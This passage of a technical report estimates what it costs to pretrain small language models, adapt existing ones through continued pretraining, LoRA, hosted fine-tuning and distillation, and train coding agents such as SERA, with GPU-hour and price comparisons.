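Ciarfaglia and colleagues blame a shortage of coding and tool-use examples in supervised fine-tuning. Tool calling made up 9.3 million of the roughly 456 million tokens in the mixture, or 2%. Examples in the format of standard benchmarks made up 31.4 million. The team took these only from training sets, but practice in the format probably still raises the model's scores on those benchmarks somewhat above its ability in general use. Adding more tool-use data would be a cheap fix because it requires no new pretraining.

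### A small model for $6,900

Training the Tsinghua group's Puro-2B, published in August 2026, took 22,514 GPU-hours over 17.6 days. The first phase cost $1,840 and the second $5,050. Luo and colleagues measured how much each of their main design choices saved.

The cheap hardware gave the largest nominal saving. At the paper's prices, an RTX 5090 offers about 2.8 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar as an H200, but most of that advantage disappears against an H100 rented at $2 an hour. Nvidia's standard driver stops these consumer cards from sending data directly to each other, and an unofficial modified driver raised the one-way transfer speed from 31.5 to 56 gigabytes per second. Groups with the standard driver can still run the same recipe, but more slowly.

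Doing most of the arithmetic in 8 bits made training 1.36 times as fast. The lower precision makes the model slightly worse, which Luo and colleagues equate to losing 2% of the computation, so the net speedup is 1.34 times.

The third saving came from the optimiser, the rule that determines how far each weight moves at every step. The group used Muon, a recent optimiser, with an addition called Hyperball that keeps the overall size of each main weight matrix fixed. This lets the developer directly set how large each step is relative to the weights, a ratio that would otherwise drift during training. In tests on smaller models, the complete recipe reached the same quality as ordinary Muon with 16% less computation.

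The last saving came from sorting the data by quality and averaging checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. Many public datasets come with quality scores, so the group sorted each dataset to put the better-scored text later in the second phase, while keeping the mixture of datasets roughly constant. Training steps normally shrink towards the end, so the model would have read the best text when it was learning least. The group therefore held the step size constant for a final stretch and averaged the weights of six late checkpoints to smooth out the resulting noise. Over 15 tests, the average score was 55.99 with shuffled data, 57.17 with sorted data and 57.81 with the full method.

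The gain of 1.8 points is worth more money than it seems, because further training improves this model so slowly. The group trained versions with shuffled data on several budgets and fitted a curve to the results:

**average score = a + b × log₂(total cost − $1,840)**

The published points imply that b is about 1, so each doubling of spending on the second phase adds roughly one point. By this curve, matching the full method with shuffled data would cost $16,550, or 2.4 times the full method's actual cost. Matching Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scores 60.7 points, would cost around $110,000 on the same curve. Both estimates extrapolate beyond the group's comparable run with shuffled data, which cost $6,900, and the curve holds only for this recipe and model size.

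Some of the apparent benefit of sorting may also come from test questions in the late data. The group did not check the whole corpus for them. However, after both versions were fine-tuned on the same examples, the one trained on sorted data still scored 1.8 to 2.0 points higher on school maths problems and 1.2 points higher across the 15 tests.

Luo and colleagues warn against multiplying the savings together, because they measured each against a different baseline. For example, the tests of the optimiser and 8-bit arithmetic used 20 training tokens per parameter, while the real run used about 700.

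### How fast the cost of the same ability falls

Luo and colleagues estimated that repeating the training of two other small models would cost about $719,000 for SmolLM3-3B, a fully open model from the company Hugging Face, and about $1.5 million for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. They multiplied the reported GPU-hours by $3.25. At $2 an hour, the estimates drop to $442,000 and $920,000. SmolLM3 is clearly better than Puro-2B, with an average score of 65.9, whereas Llama scores 52.2.

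The $4,400 version of Puro-2B is closest in ability to Qwen2-1.5B, which Alibaba released in mid-2024. Luo and colleagues estimate that Qwen2-1.5B cost $84,000 to train. Puro-2B scores 55.5 to Qwen2's 55.1, a difference too small to mean much, so the cost of training a model with this ability fell by a factor of about 19 in two years.

Most of that fall in cost comes from using less computation. By the group's own counts, their model used about a seventh as much as Qwen2, and the rest of the fall comes from a lower price per operation. A sevenfold fall in computation over two years is about 2.6-fold a year. One pair of small models is too little evidence for a general trend, especially as the later group could train on better public data.

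Models of a fixed size can improve even faster on particular skills. Ai2's previous 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.9 on AIME 2025, while Olmo 3.1 Think, which is the same size, scored 78.1, largely because it was trained to reason at length before answering.

### How far these models are from the frontier

In computation, the distance is easy to state. The table compares the three runs with the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP estimated for Grok 4.

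| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | Stated cost | Cost per 10¹⁸ FLOP | Fraction of Grok 4's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.06 × 10²⁴ (main pretraining) | $2.75 million | $2.60 | 1/470 |
| EngGPT2 | 5.7 × 10²² | €500,000 | €8.80 | 1/8,800 |
| Puro-2B | 1.4 × 10²² | $6,900 | $0.49 | 1/35,000 |

Nobody has measured the gap on agent tasks well. The main comparisons for the three models omit SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the agent tests reported for DeepSeek-V4. Olmo 3.1 Think's main comparison covers 16 tests, none of which requires using tools over many steps.

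The indirect evidence suggests a very large gap. The Tsinghua group trained Puro-2B on texts of at most 4,096 tokens, too short for most agent trajectories, and left agent skills to future work. Its score of 31 on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, is far too low for a useful coding agent. EngGPT2 can take in 32,768 tokens, but its makers say it handles long texts poorly. They had trained it on only half of their long-context data because they lacked time and money. Olmo 3 is the most plausible starting point, since it can use 65,536 tokens and is strong at maths and code. By comparison, DeepSeek-V4 can handle a million tokens and was trained extensively as an agent.

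These groups have made it affordable to run a complete training pipeline that outsiders can inspect and change. Such a pipeline is valuable for research on how training shapes a model, including some safety research. For example, Luo and colleagues could train two versions of Puro-2B that differed mainly in the order of their data and follow the difference through fine-tuning, which is impossible with downloaded weights alone. But the low cost of these models is not evidence that a small group could train a frontier agent from scratch.

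### Borrowed data and donated chips

All three recipes depend on work that somebody else paid for, and in each, larger models wrote part of the training data. Ai2 used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini to write examples of reasoning, and Qwen3 to rewrite web pages about maths. About 14% of EngGPT2's pretraining tokens come from an Nvidia collection that DeepSeek and Qwen3 models generated, and almost half of its midtraining data came from Ai2's release of the Olmo 3 post-training data. The Tsinghua corpus also includes synthetic text, and the group chose the sources for the corpus by training Alibaba's small Qwen3-0.6B on samples of each.

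In a short trial at Ai2, adding the reasoning examples from OpenAI's models to web text raised the HumanEval score from 7.9 to 19.5 and the school maths score from 18.4 to 26.8.

The developers disclose these sources and treat them mainly as a question of licences. Ai2 regenerated some datasets with Qwen3 because the originals, written by Llama models, carried restrictions. Ciarfaglia and colleagues note that the licences of the models they distilled from permit distillation. They also report that Nvidia's terms require any released model trained on its collection to meet conditions in the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. These conditions fit poorly with their description of EngGPT2 as a "sovereign" European model.

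Donated computing is a weaker objection, at least for the smallest run. The investment firm Yanfu Investments supplied computing that helped the Tsinghua group expand from 24 GPUs to 96 for the second phase. On 24 GPUs, that phase would have taken a little over three weeks instead of one, at no greater cost per token. A server with eight of these cards costs about $1,760 a month, according to the group, so many university laboratories could pay for the three servers needed for 24 GPUs. The EngGPT2 paper refers to an allocation of GPU-hours, the kind that public computing programmes grant, so the €500,000 may be the value of a grant rather than a sum anyone paid.

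Using other models' text does not make the runs more expensive to repeat, because most of the pretraining data are now public. But it makes the results weaker evidence that a group can train a model independently of the large developers. A group that needed to exclude such text would probably get a model that is worse at maths and code for the same money.

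## What do continued training and fine-tuning cost?

In October 2026 the Indian company Gnani.AI released Evon, a 30-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages. Its recorded training took about 53,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $106,000 at $2 an hour, about 4% of the stated cost of Olmo 3. Gnani could train Evon with so little compute because it started from Nemotron 3 Nano, a base model that Nvidia had trained and released for anyone to use.

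*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) lists the GPU-hours for each stage, so Evon is a rare case where outsiders can see what several kinds of adaptation cost on the same model. Gnani used H200 chips, and at the $4 an hour that Luo and colleagues assume for an H200, every dollar figure for Evon would double.

### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining costs as much per token as pretraining, so all the savings come from using fewer tokens. *DACP* (2025) describes a model for summarising phone conversations that needed 50 billion tokens of continued pretraining. Training the hypothetical 30-billion-parameter model from the earlier sections on that many tokens would cost about $12,600. Evon used 1.27 trillion tokens, which would cost about $321,000 on the same model.

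The main technical problem is forgetting. A model stores old and new knowledge in the same weights, and a training step on new text changes those weights to lower the error on that text, without protecting what the model already knew. The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing old data into the new, so that each step must also keep the error low on the old kind of text. In DACP, half of the 50 billion tokens were general educational web pages, included for replay. Replay is one of the simplest methods, and the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) finds that it often remains effective.

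Replaying old training text costs money, because every old token takes as much computation as a new one. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) notes that too much replay also keeps the model from learning the new material. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) compared two ways of choosing replay data with the same total number of tokens, and the one that covered a wider range of facts led to noticeably less forgetting. *When to Review* (2026) schedules individual examples for review, like flashcards, so that less of the budget is spent on text the model still remembers.

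Many open-weight models come without their training data, so developers can't replay it. *Forgetting in Language Models* proposes having the original model generate the replay text instead. This was easier for Gnani because Nvidia published most of Nemotron's training data along with the weights.

Replay had a large effect in one small part of Evon's training. Gnani added 32,000 tokens to the model's vocabulary so that Indian words would split into fewer pieces, and first trained only the weights for those new tokens. After training on Indian text alone, the model's score on HellaSwag, an English test of common sense, fell from 79% to 50%. With 10% English text mixed in, it stayed at 79%. The rest of the model was fixed both times, but the new tokens could still affect its English because the model selects each next token from the old and new ones together.

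That stage took only 139 GPU-hours, and it reduced the compute needed for later stages by lowering the average number of tokens per word in the eight languages from 3.5 to 2.2. Based on the published figures for each language, the Indian-language text in the first and largest stage of continued pretraining would have taken about 650 billion tokens with the old vocabulary instead of 428 billion. Training on the extra tokens would have taken roughly 5,700 more GPU-hours.

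Forgetting also depends on the size of the training steps. Gnani tried four step sizes, training on a billion tokens with each. The largest gave the lowest error on held-out, mostly Indian text, but the company chose a step a tenth as large, which best preserved the HellaSwag score.

### What Evon's training took

The first stage of continued pretraining covered 974 billion tokens, about 55% of them English, and took 25,147 GPU-hours. A second stage on 195 billion tokens of better text took 4,988 GPU-hours, and a third on 100 billion tokens of long documents took 4,977. The third stage took nearly twice as many GPU-hours per token as the first because the model does about 80% more arithmetic per token at a text length of 131,072 tokens. Together the three stages took 35,112 GPU-hours, or about $70,000 at $2 an hour.

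On MILU, a test of knowledge in Indian languages, the score rose from 40.6 to 53.2. The average over nine English tests fell from 70.6 to 68.0. Most of the nine scores fell by less than three points, but the MMLU-Pro score fell by ten. So training on a mixture of mostly English text did not prevent forgetting. Much of that English was code, and the score on a programming test rose slightly, which fits the finding that replay mainly preserves the skills covered by the replayed data.

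Gnani may have needed far fewer tokens to get most of the benefit. A separate trial used 120 billion tokens, an eighth as many as the whole first stage, and about $6,000 of chip time. It raised the average MILU score across nine languages by about 8 points, more than 60% of the first stage's 13-point gain. A group with a small budget could reasonably stop at 120 billion tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning took another 17,205 GPU-hours, about half as many as continued pretraining. At the speeds Gnani measured, this is enough to process about 460 billion tokens. In the final round, the model learned only from the tokens in the assistant's answers, about 18% of those it processed. The chips also had to process the rest, such as users' questions and tool results, as context. Supervised fine-tuning can be smaller. Ciarfaglia and colleagues report that EngGPT2's whole post-training took 4,000 GPU-hours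 on slower chips.

Reinforcement learning took 763 GPU-hours and cost about $1,500. It raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 49 to 85. Raj and colleagues traced about 94% of that gain to formatting, because the model had learned to put its final answer in the box where the grading program looks for it. But none of the rewards required an answer in the language of the question. On one reading test in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 9% to 92%, and the score fell by more than half. The model could apparently still read the languages, so this inexpensive last stage had hidden some of the ability gained in the expensive first stage. In an unreleased version, Gnani added a reward for using the right language, along with other changes, and the score on this test rose above its starting point.

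These hours cover only the stages that led to the released model, not tests, retries, discarded runs, trial mixtures, or the computation for translating training data. The 120-billion-token trial would have taken about 3,100 GPU-hours at the speed of the main run. Gnani also threw away one round of supervised fine-tuning because of an error in splitting the data. The true total is therefore higher than 53,000 GPU-hours, though nobody outside the company can say by how much.

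The largest omission is the cost of pretraining the base model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 31.6 billion parameters, 3.2 billion of them active, that Nvidia trained on 25 trillion tokens. Nvidia gives no cost, but Evon has nearly the same design, so Gnani's training speed is a good guide. At 10,826 tokens per second on each chip, 25 trillion tokens would take about 641,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.3 million. Gnani's chips ran at about 25% utilisation. If Nvidia reached 40%, the base took about 400,000 GPU-hours and cost $800,000. Evon's continued pretraining therefore cost 5% to 9% as much as pretraining the base.

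Some evidence also suggests that continued pretraining cannot fully make up for data missing from the base model's original training. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), models trained on specialised text during pretraining kept an advantage over models trained on it only afterwards, however much replay the later training included. The advantage was largest for subjects that were rare in the original data, where developers have the most reason to adapt a model.

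### Full fine-tuning and memory

Fine-tuning on a hundred million tokens costs almost nothing in chip time, but updating every weight takes a lot of memory. The usual recipe stores five numbers for each parameter:

- the weight itself, in 16 bits (2 bytes)
- its gradient, which is the direction and size of the correction (2 bytes)
- a running average of past gradients (4 bytes)
- a running average of their squares (4 bytes)
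- a more precise copy of the weight (4 bytes), because many corrections are so small that 16-bit rounding would erase them

Adam, the most common optimiser, keeps two running averages for each weight and uses them to set the size of that weight's step. Together with the weights and gradients, these averages take 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 30 billion parameters needs 480 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the job needs at least six. In practice it needs a server with eight, because the chips must also hold the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. Running the finished model requires only the 16-bit weights, which take 60 gigabytes and fit on one chip.

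Recipes that store the optimizer's running averages less precisely need less memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model takes at least 560 gigabytes, or 8 bytes per parameter. The usual recipe would need 1,120 gigabytes.

A mixture-of-experts design does not reduce the memory needed to train all of a model's parameters. Evon does as much computation as a model with about 3 billion parameters, but training all of its parameters takes about 508 gigabytes of memory.

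The contrast between the low price of fine-tuning and the memory it needs is sharper for larger models. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes an adaptation of Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super for British and Welsh use. Its training mixture has about 712 million tokens, mostly records of agents at work. Only 12 billion parameters are active per token, so one pass of full fine-tuning over that mixture would take about 36 H100-hours at 40% utilisation and cost $72. But fine-tuning would need 1.9 terabytes of memory, so the developer would have to rent at least 24 linked H100s for an hour and a half.

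### LoRA

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this. It leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, which are the only parts that training changes:

**W′ = W + (α/r) × BA**

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α is a constant that scales the addition. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the base model.

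A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Together they have 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the original number.

Only the trained weights need gradients and averages. If the added matrices total 150 million parameters, 0.5% as many as the hypothetical 30-billion-parameter model has, they take 2.4 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter. The fixed weights take another 60 gigabytes. Memory falls from 480 gigabytes to about 62, which fits on a single H100 if the training texts are short.

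LoRA reduces computation much less. *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025 by Thinking Machines, a company that sells fine-tuning, calculates the saving for a single matrix. Full fine-tuning needs three full-size multiplications for each token, and LoRA skips only the one that produces the correction for W, since W no longer changes. For the matrix above, the work falls from 50.3 million multiplications per token to 33.9 million, or 67% of the original. At that ratio, the $25 fine-tuning job would cost about $17.

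The quantised form, QLoRA, reduces memory further by storing each fixed weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The 30 billion weights then take 15 gigabytes, and the whole job fits in the 32 gigabytes of an RTX 5090. QLoRA does not reduce the arithmetic, because the chip converts the weights back to 16 bits whenever it uses them, which takes extra time. At 40% utilisation, one card would need at least 40 hours to train on the 100 million tokens, which would cost its owner about $12.

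### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines trained Llama and Qwen models using LoRA with ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best step size for each setting. On two public datasets of instructions and reasoning, high-rank LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning and reached about the same error. Low-rank LoRA learned as fast at first but then slowed, apparently because the added matrices could not hold any more information.

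A rough calculation predicts where that happens. Networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and a typical token of training text carries about 1 bit that the model could not already predict. Memorising 100 million tokens would take about 50 million parameters, well within the example adapter's 150 million. Memorising Evon's 1.27 trillion tokens of continued pretraining would take about 635 billion parameters. No model of this size memorises that much text, or needs to, but full training has about 200 times the capacity of the small adapter. This explains why researchers agree that LoRA does worse when training resembles pretraining.

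Reinforcement learning needs the fewest trainable parameters. An attempt that gets a single score provides about one bit of information, however many tokens it contains. Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters. In those experiments, even rank-1 adapters did as well as full fine-tuning.

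A test of writing up clinical conversations by the hosting company Baseten (2025) is consistent with this. At 30,000 examples, ranks 1 and 4 fell behind, while rank 8 and above kept up. Each example had about 1,000 output tokens, or about 30 million in total. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the calculation would put the limit between ranks 4 and 8, though such close agreement is partly luck.

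Older studies were less favourable to LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises a 2024 comparison on code and mathematics in which LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Rank 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining. Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up LoRA. Many early users added matrices only to the attention layers, and Thinking Machines found that this does worse even with the same number of trained parameters. The QLoRA paper reported something similar in 2023.

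Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best with a step size about ten times as large as the best one for full fine-tuning, so comparing the two methods at the same step size puts one of them at a disadvantage. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to step size than full fine-tuning is, but in Thinking Machines' reinforcement learning experiments, LoRA tolerated a wider range of step sizes than full fine-tuning did.

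The evidence that LoRA matches full fine-tuning is good for ordinary post-training, with two reservations. First, Thinking Machines sells a service that offers only LoRA, so the result suits its business. This is less of a worry because Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives instructions for repeating the experiments. Second, for supervised fine-tuning, Thinking Machines compared average prediction error, not success at tasks. Fireworks AI's *three tests to run before you switch from LoRa to FullFT* points out that a model can reach almost no training error and still fail at tasks where one wrong step spoils the whole answer, such as running a program by hand. An agent's work is often like this.

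Models trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning can also differ even when their scores are equal. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods change the structure of the weight matrices in very different ways. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, models also stay closer to the base model's behaviour after instruction tuning with LoRA. This helps limit forgetting, but a researcher who wants to know how full fine-tuning changes a model cannot assume that a LoRA experiment will show the same changes.

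### What hosted services charge

A developer can also pay someone else to run the chips. Thinking Machines' service, Tinker, charges per million tokens. It keeps one copy of a base model in memory for many customers, each with their own small matrices. The table gives the cost of training on 100 million tokens at the autumn 2026 rates in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*.

| Base model | Parameters (total / active) | Price per million training tokens | 100 million tokens |
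|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion / all | $0.44 | $44 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion / 5 billion | $0.74 | $74 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion / 3 billion | $1.18 | $118 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion / all | $4.10 | $410 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | $32.00 | $3,200 |

For the 27-billion-parameter model, the formulas give a chip cost of about $15, so the hosted price is 27 times as high. The difference pays for idle time, engineering and profit. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) estimates that the hosted price for an 8-billion-parameter model is four to five times the chip cost, using an A100 at $1.30 an hour. Huynh works for Beam, which rents out chips and competes with Tinker, but the speed used in the estimate corresponds to a reasonable utilisation of about 40%. According to Huynh, renting a chip becomes cheaper than using Tinker once a developer can keep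 the chip busy 40–50% of the time.

Hosting is most useful for the largest models. The 16-bit weights of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model alone take up 5.6 terabytes, so hardly any university group could hold the model in memory, but many could pay $3,200 for hosting.

Reinforcement learning costs more per training token because the service charges separately for the text the model generates. Prime Intellect's *Models & Pricing* likewise lists separate prices for input, output and training. Prices also change quickly. In July 2026, Tinker raised its rates for generated text by about half and its training rates by about a tenth.

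The choice is narrower for closed models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 at $25 per million tokens, or $2,500 for 100 million. It listed no newer general model for fine-tuning. OpenAI is closing the service and no longer accepts new users, so outsiders who want to fine-tune a current model will mostly have to use an open-weight one.

### Distillation

Distillation replaces human-written examples with the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher. Usually, a developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, discards the bad answers, and fine-tunes the student model on the rest. This training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with or without LoRA, so the only new cost is producing the training text.

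Generating the training data with a teacher model usually costs more than training the student model on it. At Tinker's rates, 100 million tokens from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight model, cost $750. The same amount from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $5,000 in September 2026, or half that for jobs that could wait. Training the student on 100 million tokens takes $25 of chip time.

Large-scale distillation costs far less for developers who can run the teacher model on their own chips than for those who pay hosted prices. For Nemotron's pretraining, Nvidia used a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, to write 4.3 million worked answers to science questions, about 32 billion tokens. Assuming 2 FLOP per active parameter per token and 10% utilisation, this takes about 3,900 H100-hours, or $7,800. The low utilisation is in line with how slowly models generate text.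 At the hosted price for the similar Qwen model above, the same tokens would cost $238,000.

In a second form, called on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher grades every token. At each position the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. Gnani used this to repair an experimental version of Evon that had improved at knowledge and reasoning but lost other abilities. The quantity to be minimised was the average over all positions of

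**½ KL(teacher ‖ student) + ½ KL(student ‖ teacher)**

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term penalises the student for neglecting tokens the teacher considers likely, and the second for favouring tokens the teacher considers unlikely. With about 30,000 prompts, the method recovered 81% of what the model had lost, even though none of the prompts came from the damaged tasks. On reading tests, it recovered 84% of the loss. Averaging the weights of the two models, which needs almost no computation, recovered 41%.

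On-policy distillation can cost less than the common form because the teacher processes text the student has generated instead of generating the text itself, which is more expensive. On Tinker, 100 million tokens with the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model as teacher and the 35-billion-parameter one as student cost about $416 on-policy, against $868 for the common form. But on-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities, so in practice the developer usually needs an open-weight teacher.

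A student rarely surpasses its teacher at the tasks it learns this way. Training minimises the difference between the student's answers and the teacher's, so it also pushes the student to copy the teacher's mistakes. Developers can help the student do better by keeping only answers that a program has verified, combining several teachers, or adding reinforcement learning afterwards. A student can also start out stronger than its teacher in some areas and keep some of that advantage. Gnani's repaired model kept all of its advantage over its teacher on MMLU-Pro and about three quarters of it in code and mathematics, but its score on school maths in Indian languages fell by 4.8 points.

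### The costs side by side

The first three rows give the hours Gnani logged. Their base is the estimate for Nemotron 3 Nano of 641,000 GPU-hours and $1.3 million. The other rows are calculations for 100 million tokens and the hypothetical 30-billion-parameter model, which takes 758,000 GPU-hours and $1.5 million to pretrain. Chip time costs $2 an hour throughout.

| Method | GPU-hours | Cost | Share of the base's cost |
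|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, 1.27 trillion tokens | 35,112 | $70,200 | 5.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning of all weights, about 460 billion tokens | 17,205 | $34,400 | 2.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 763 | $1,500 | 0.1% |
| Distillation, teacher's text at $7.50 per million tokens | 13, plus the teacher's | $775 | 0.05% |
| LoRA on a hosted service (27-billion-parameter model) | included in the price | $410 | 0.03% |
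| Distillation, teacher on the developer's own chips | 25 | $50 | 0.003% |
| Full fine-tuning | 13 | $25 | 0.002% |
| LoRA | 8 | $17 | 0.001% |

These prices exclude the cost of training the base model, which somebody else paid. Gnani could spend $70,000 on continued pretraining because Nvidia had spent roughly a million dollars on Nemotron and then released it for free. A group that needs a base model nobody has released, such as one trained without a certain kind of data, has to pay for pretraining before the prices in the table apply.

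## What does it cost to turn an existing model into an agent?

The cheapest way to turn an existing model into an agent is to leave its weights unchanged and write a scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. The developer then pays only for the tokens the model reads and writes. Further training can make the model better at using the tools. In published examples from 2025 and 2026, the chip time for this training cost between about $100 and $20,000.

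### Agents without training

A scaffold can be simple. SWE-agent, a common one for programming, lets the model view files, edit them, run shell commands and submit its work.

Small details of the scaffold greatly affect how well an agent performs. Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Ai2, writes in a blog post that in 2024 an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters fixed almost none of the software bugs in SWE-bench. The model often got function names slightly wrong when looking them up. Dettmers changed the scaffold to search for the closest existing name, and the model solved 7% of the tasks. Adding closing tags that the model sometimes left out raised this to 14%, and similar repairs raised it to 24%, about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o at the time.

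Most of the tokens an agent uses are text it has already read. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold sends the whole conversation again at every step. If each step adds the same amount of text, an agent that takes twice as many steps rereads about four times as much. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in a typical programming attempt with 35 calls, the model rereads 749,000 tokens of earlier conversation, reads about 24,000 tokens of new tool results, and writes 7,700 tokens.

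Providers give a large discount on text they have recently processed. With this discount, the attempt cost $0.41 on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with $2.43 at the full input price. The same attempt cost $0.11 on GLM-4.6, a large open-weight model from Z.ai, and less than $0.04 on the smaller GLM-4.5-Air.

Longer tasks cost more. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran agents on MyPCBench, a set of 184 everyday tasks on a simulated personal computer. Each attempt at a task cost about $1.41 with either GPT 5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts.

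Downloading an open-weight model doesn't necessarily save money. Hu and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on a server with eight AMD GPUs, one task at a time, and each attempt took about 16 minutes. Each attempt therefore used 2.1 GPU-hours, which costs $4.24 at $2 per GPU-hour, and the model completed 9% of the tasks. Running many attempts at once on the same server would cut the cost considerably.

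### SWE-bench Verified

Most work on coding agents reports scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers judged solvable. Each task comes from a real issue in one of 12 public Python projects. The agent receives the issue description and the code, and must produce a patch, which is a list of lines to add and delete. It solves the task if the patch makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others.

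The scores depend on the scaffold and the context length, which is the amount of text the agent can process at once, as well as on the model. Shen and colleagues list Qwen 3-32B at 24.4%, while *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 8.4% for the same model with a simpler scaffold that offers only a command line. Devstral-Small-2, an open-weight coding model from the French company Mistral, scores 50.0% with 32,000 tokens of context, 59.1% with 64,000 and 68.0% with 256,000.

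Chance also affects results. Shen and colleagues repeated 78 experiments three times each and found a typical standard deviation of 1.2 points between repeats. Many papers on coding agents report improvements of one to three points from a single run.

High scores are suspect mainly because the issues, code and accepted fixes are all public. A model's pretraining data may have included the answers, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their base model's data probably included the projects. The tasks also cover a narrow range of work, since 231 of the 500 come from one project, the web framework Django. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored about 81% in the spring of 2026, so the benchmark no longer separates the best models well.

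### Supervised training on trajectories: SERA

Ai2 released SERA, a family of fully open coding agents, in January 2026. The main model is Qwen 3-32B after supervised fine-tuning on trajectories written by a stronger teacher, so the method is a form of distillation. Earlier projects of this kind planted bugs in working code, had a teacher fix them, and kept the trajectories whose patches passed the project's tests. Setting up those tests for many projects takes a lot of work. SERA does without them:

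1. **First rollout.** The pipeline picks a random function in a project and tells the teacher that a certain type of bug lies somewhere downstream of it. The type comes from a list of 51. Usually nobody has planted a bug, so the teacher looks around and finds something to improve, such as a missing check or unclear code. The result is a trajectory and a patch, P1.
2. **Synthetic pull request.** The teacher turns this trajectory into a description of the change, like those programmers write when they propose one. It gets a real description from SWE-bench Verified as a model for the format.
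3. **Second rollout.** The teacher starts again from the original code, with only the description, and tries to make the same change. This gives a second trajectory and a second patch, P2.
4. **Overlap check.** A program compares the two patches line by line.

The overlap score is the share of the first patch's lines that reappear in the second:

**r = |P2 ∩ P1| / |P1|**

If the first patch changes ten lines and the second reproduces six of them, r is 0.6. The check doesn't run the code, so a high r means only that the teacher made a similar change twice.

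Even this check mattered little. Shen and colleagues trained students on second rollouts with different minimum values of r, using up to 7,400 examples, and found no significant difference in the scores. They then trained their best general model without requiring any overlap. They argue that even a rollout that ends in a wrong patch usefully demonstrates how to search a codebase and turn a request into an edit. With three repeats per setting, though, the experiment could have missed a difference of a point or two.

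The best model, SERA-32B, solves 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified with 32,000 tokens of context and 54.2% with 64,000. Those were the best scores for any fully open model of its size, and about twice what Qwen 3-32B scored before the training. But the leading models in the spring of 2026 scored 81%, and Dettmers, who co-wrote the SERA paper, says a 32-billion-parameter model will not give frontier performance.

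### What the $2,000 covers

Shen and colleagues report that generating the data for SERA-32B and training on them took 40 GPU-days, or about $2,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. That figure seems too low given their own unit prices. The run with the matching score used 25,224 second rollouts from GLM-4.6, which would cost about $4,300 at the paper's price of $0.17 for generating one trajectory and training on it. Each second rollout also needs a first one, and these would add about $2,900 in total if the developer had no other use for them.

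The research behind the recipe cost more. The group generated roughly 360,000 trajectories for its experiments, which cost around $46,000 at the same unit prices. It started with 32 GPUs and later had 96. Salaries are an additional cost, although the team was small, and Ai2 (2026) says that a single researcher did most of the work.

Matching Devstral-Small-2 would cost $9,000 according to the paper's introduction, but the appendices give figures from $6,000 to $47,000, depending on the teacher, who runs it, and which of two calculations is used. All these figures come from extrapolating a curve. In the measured runs with GLM-4.5-Air as the teacher, the score rose from 33.5% at $75 to 46.6% at $2,987, or about 2.5 points each time the cost doubled. If that rate held, reaching 50% would cost about $7,800. The curve flattens as spending grows, so the true figure is probably higher with this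 teacher. With GLM-4.6 as the teacher, SERA-32B already scores within the noise of Devstral at 32,000 tokens of context, but it is five points behind at 64,000 because the group trained it only on shorter texts.

The Decoder's *Allen AI's SERA brings open coding agents to private repos* reported different figures: $400 to match earlier open-source results and $12,000 to match leading industry models. The $400 is probably rounded from $352, the paper's estimate of the cost to reach 39.4%, the score of an earlier open agent. The $12,000 most likely refers to matching small open-weight models such as Devstral-Small-2, because it falls within the paper's range for that model and SERA does not come close to the leading closed models.

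### Specialising in one codebase

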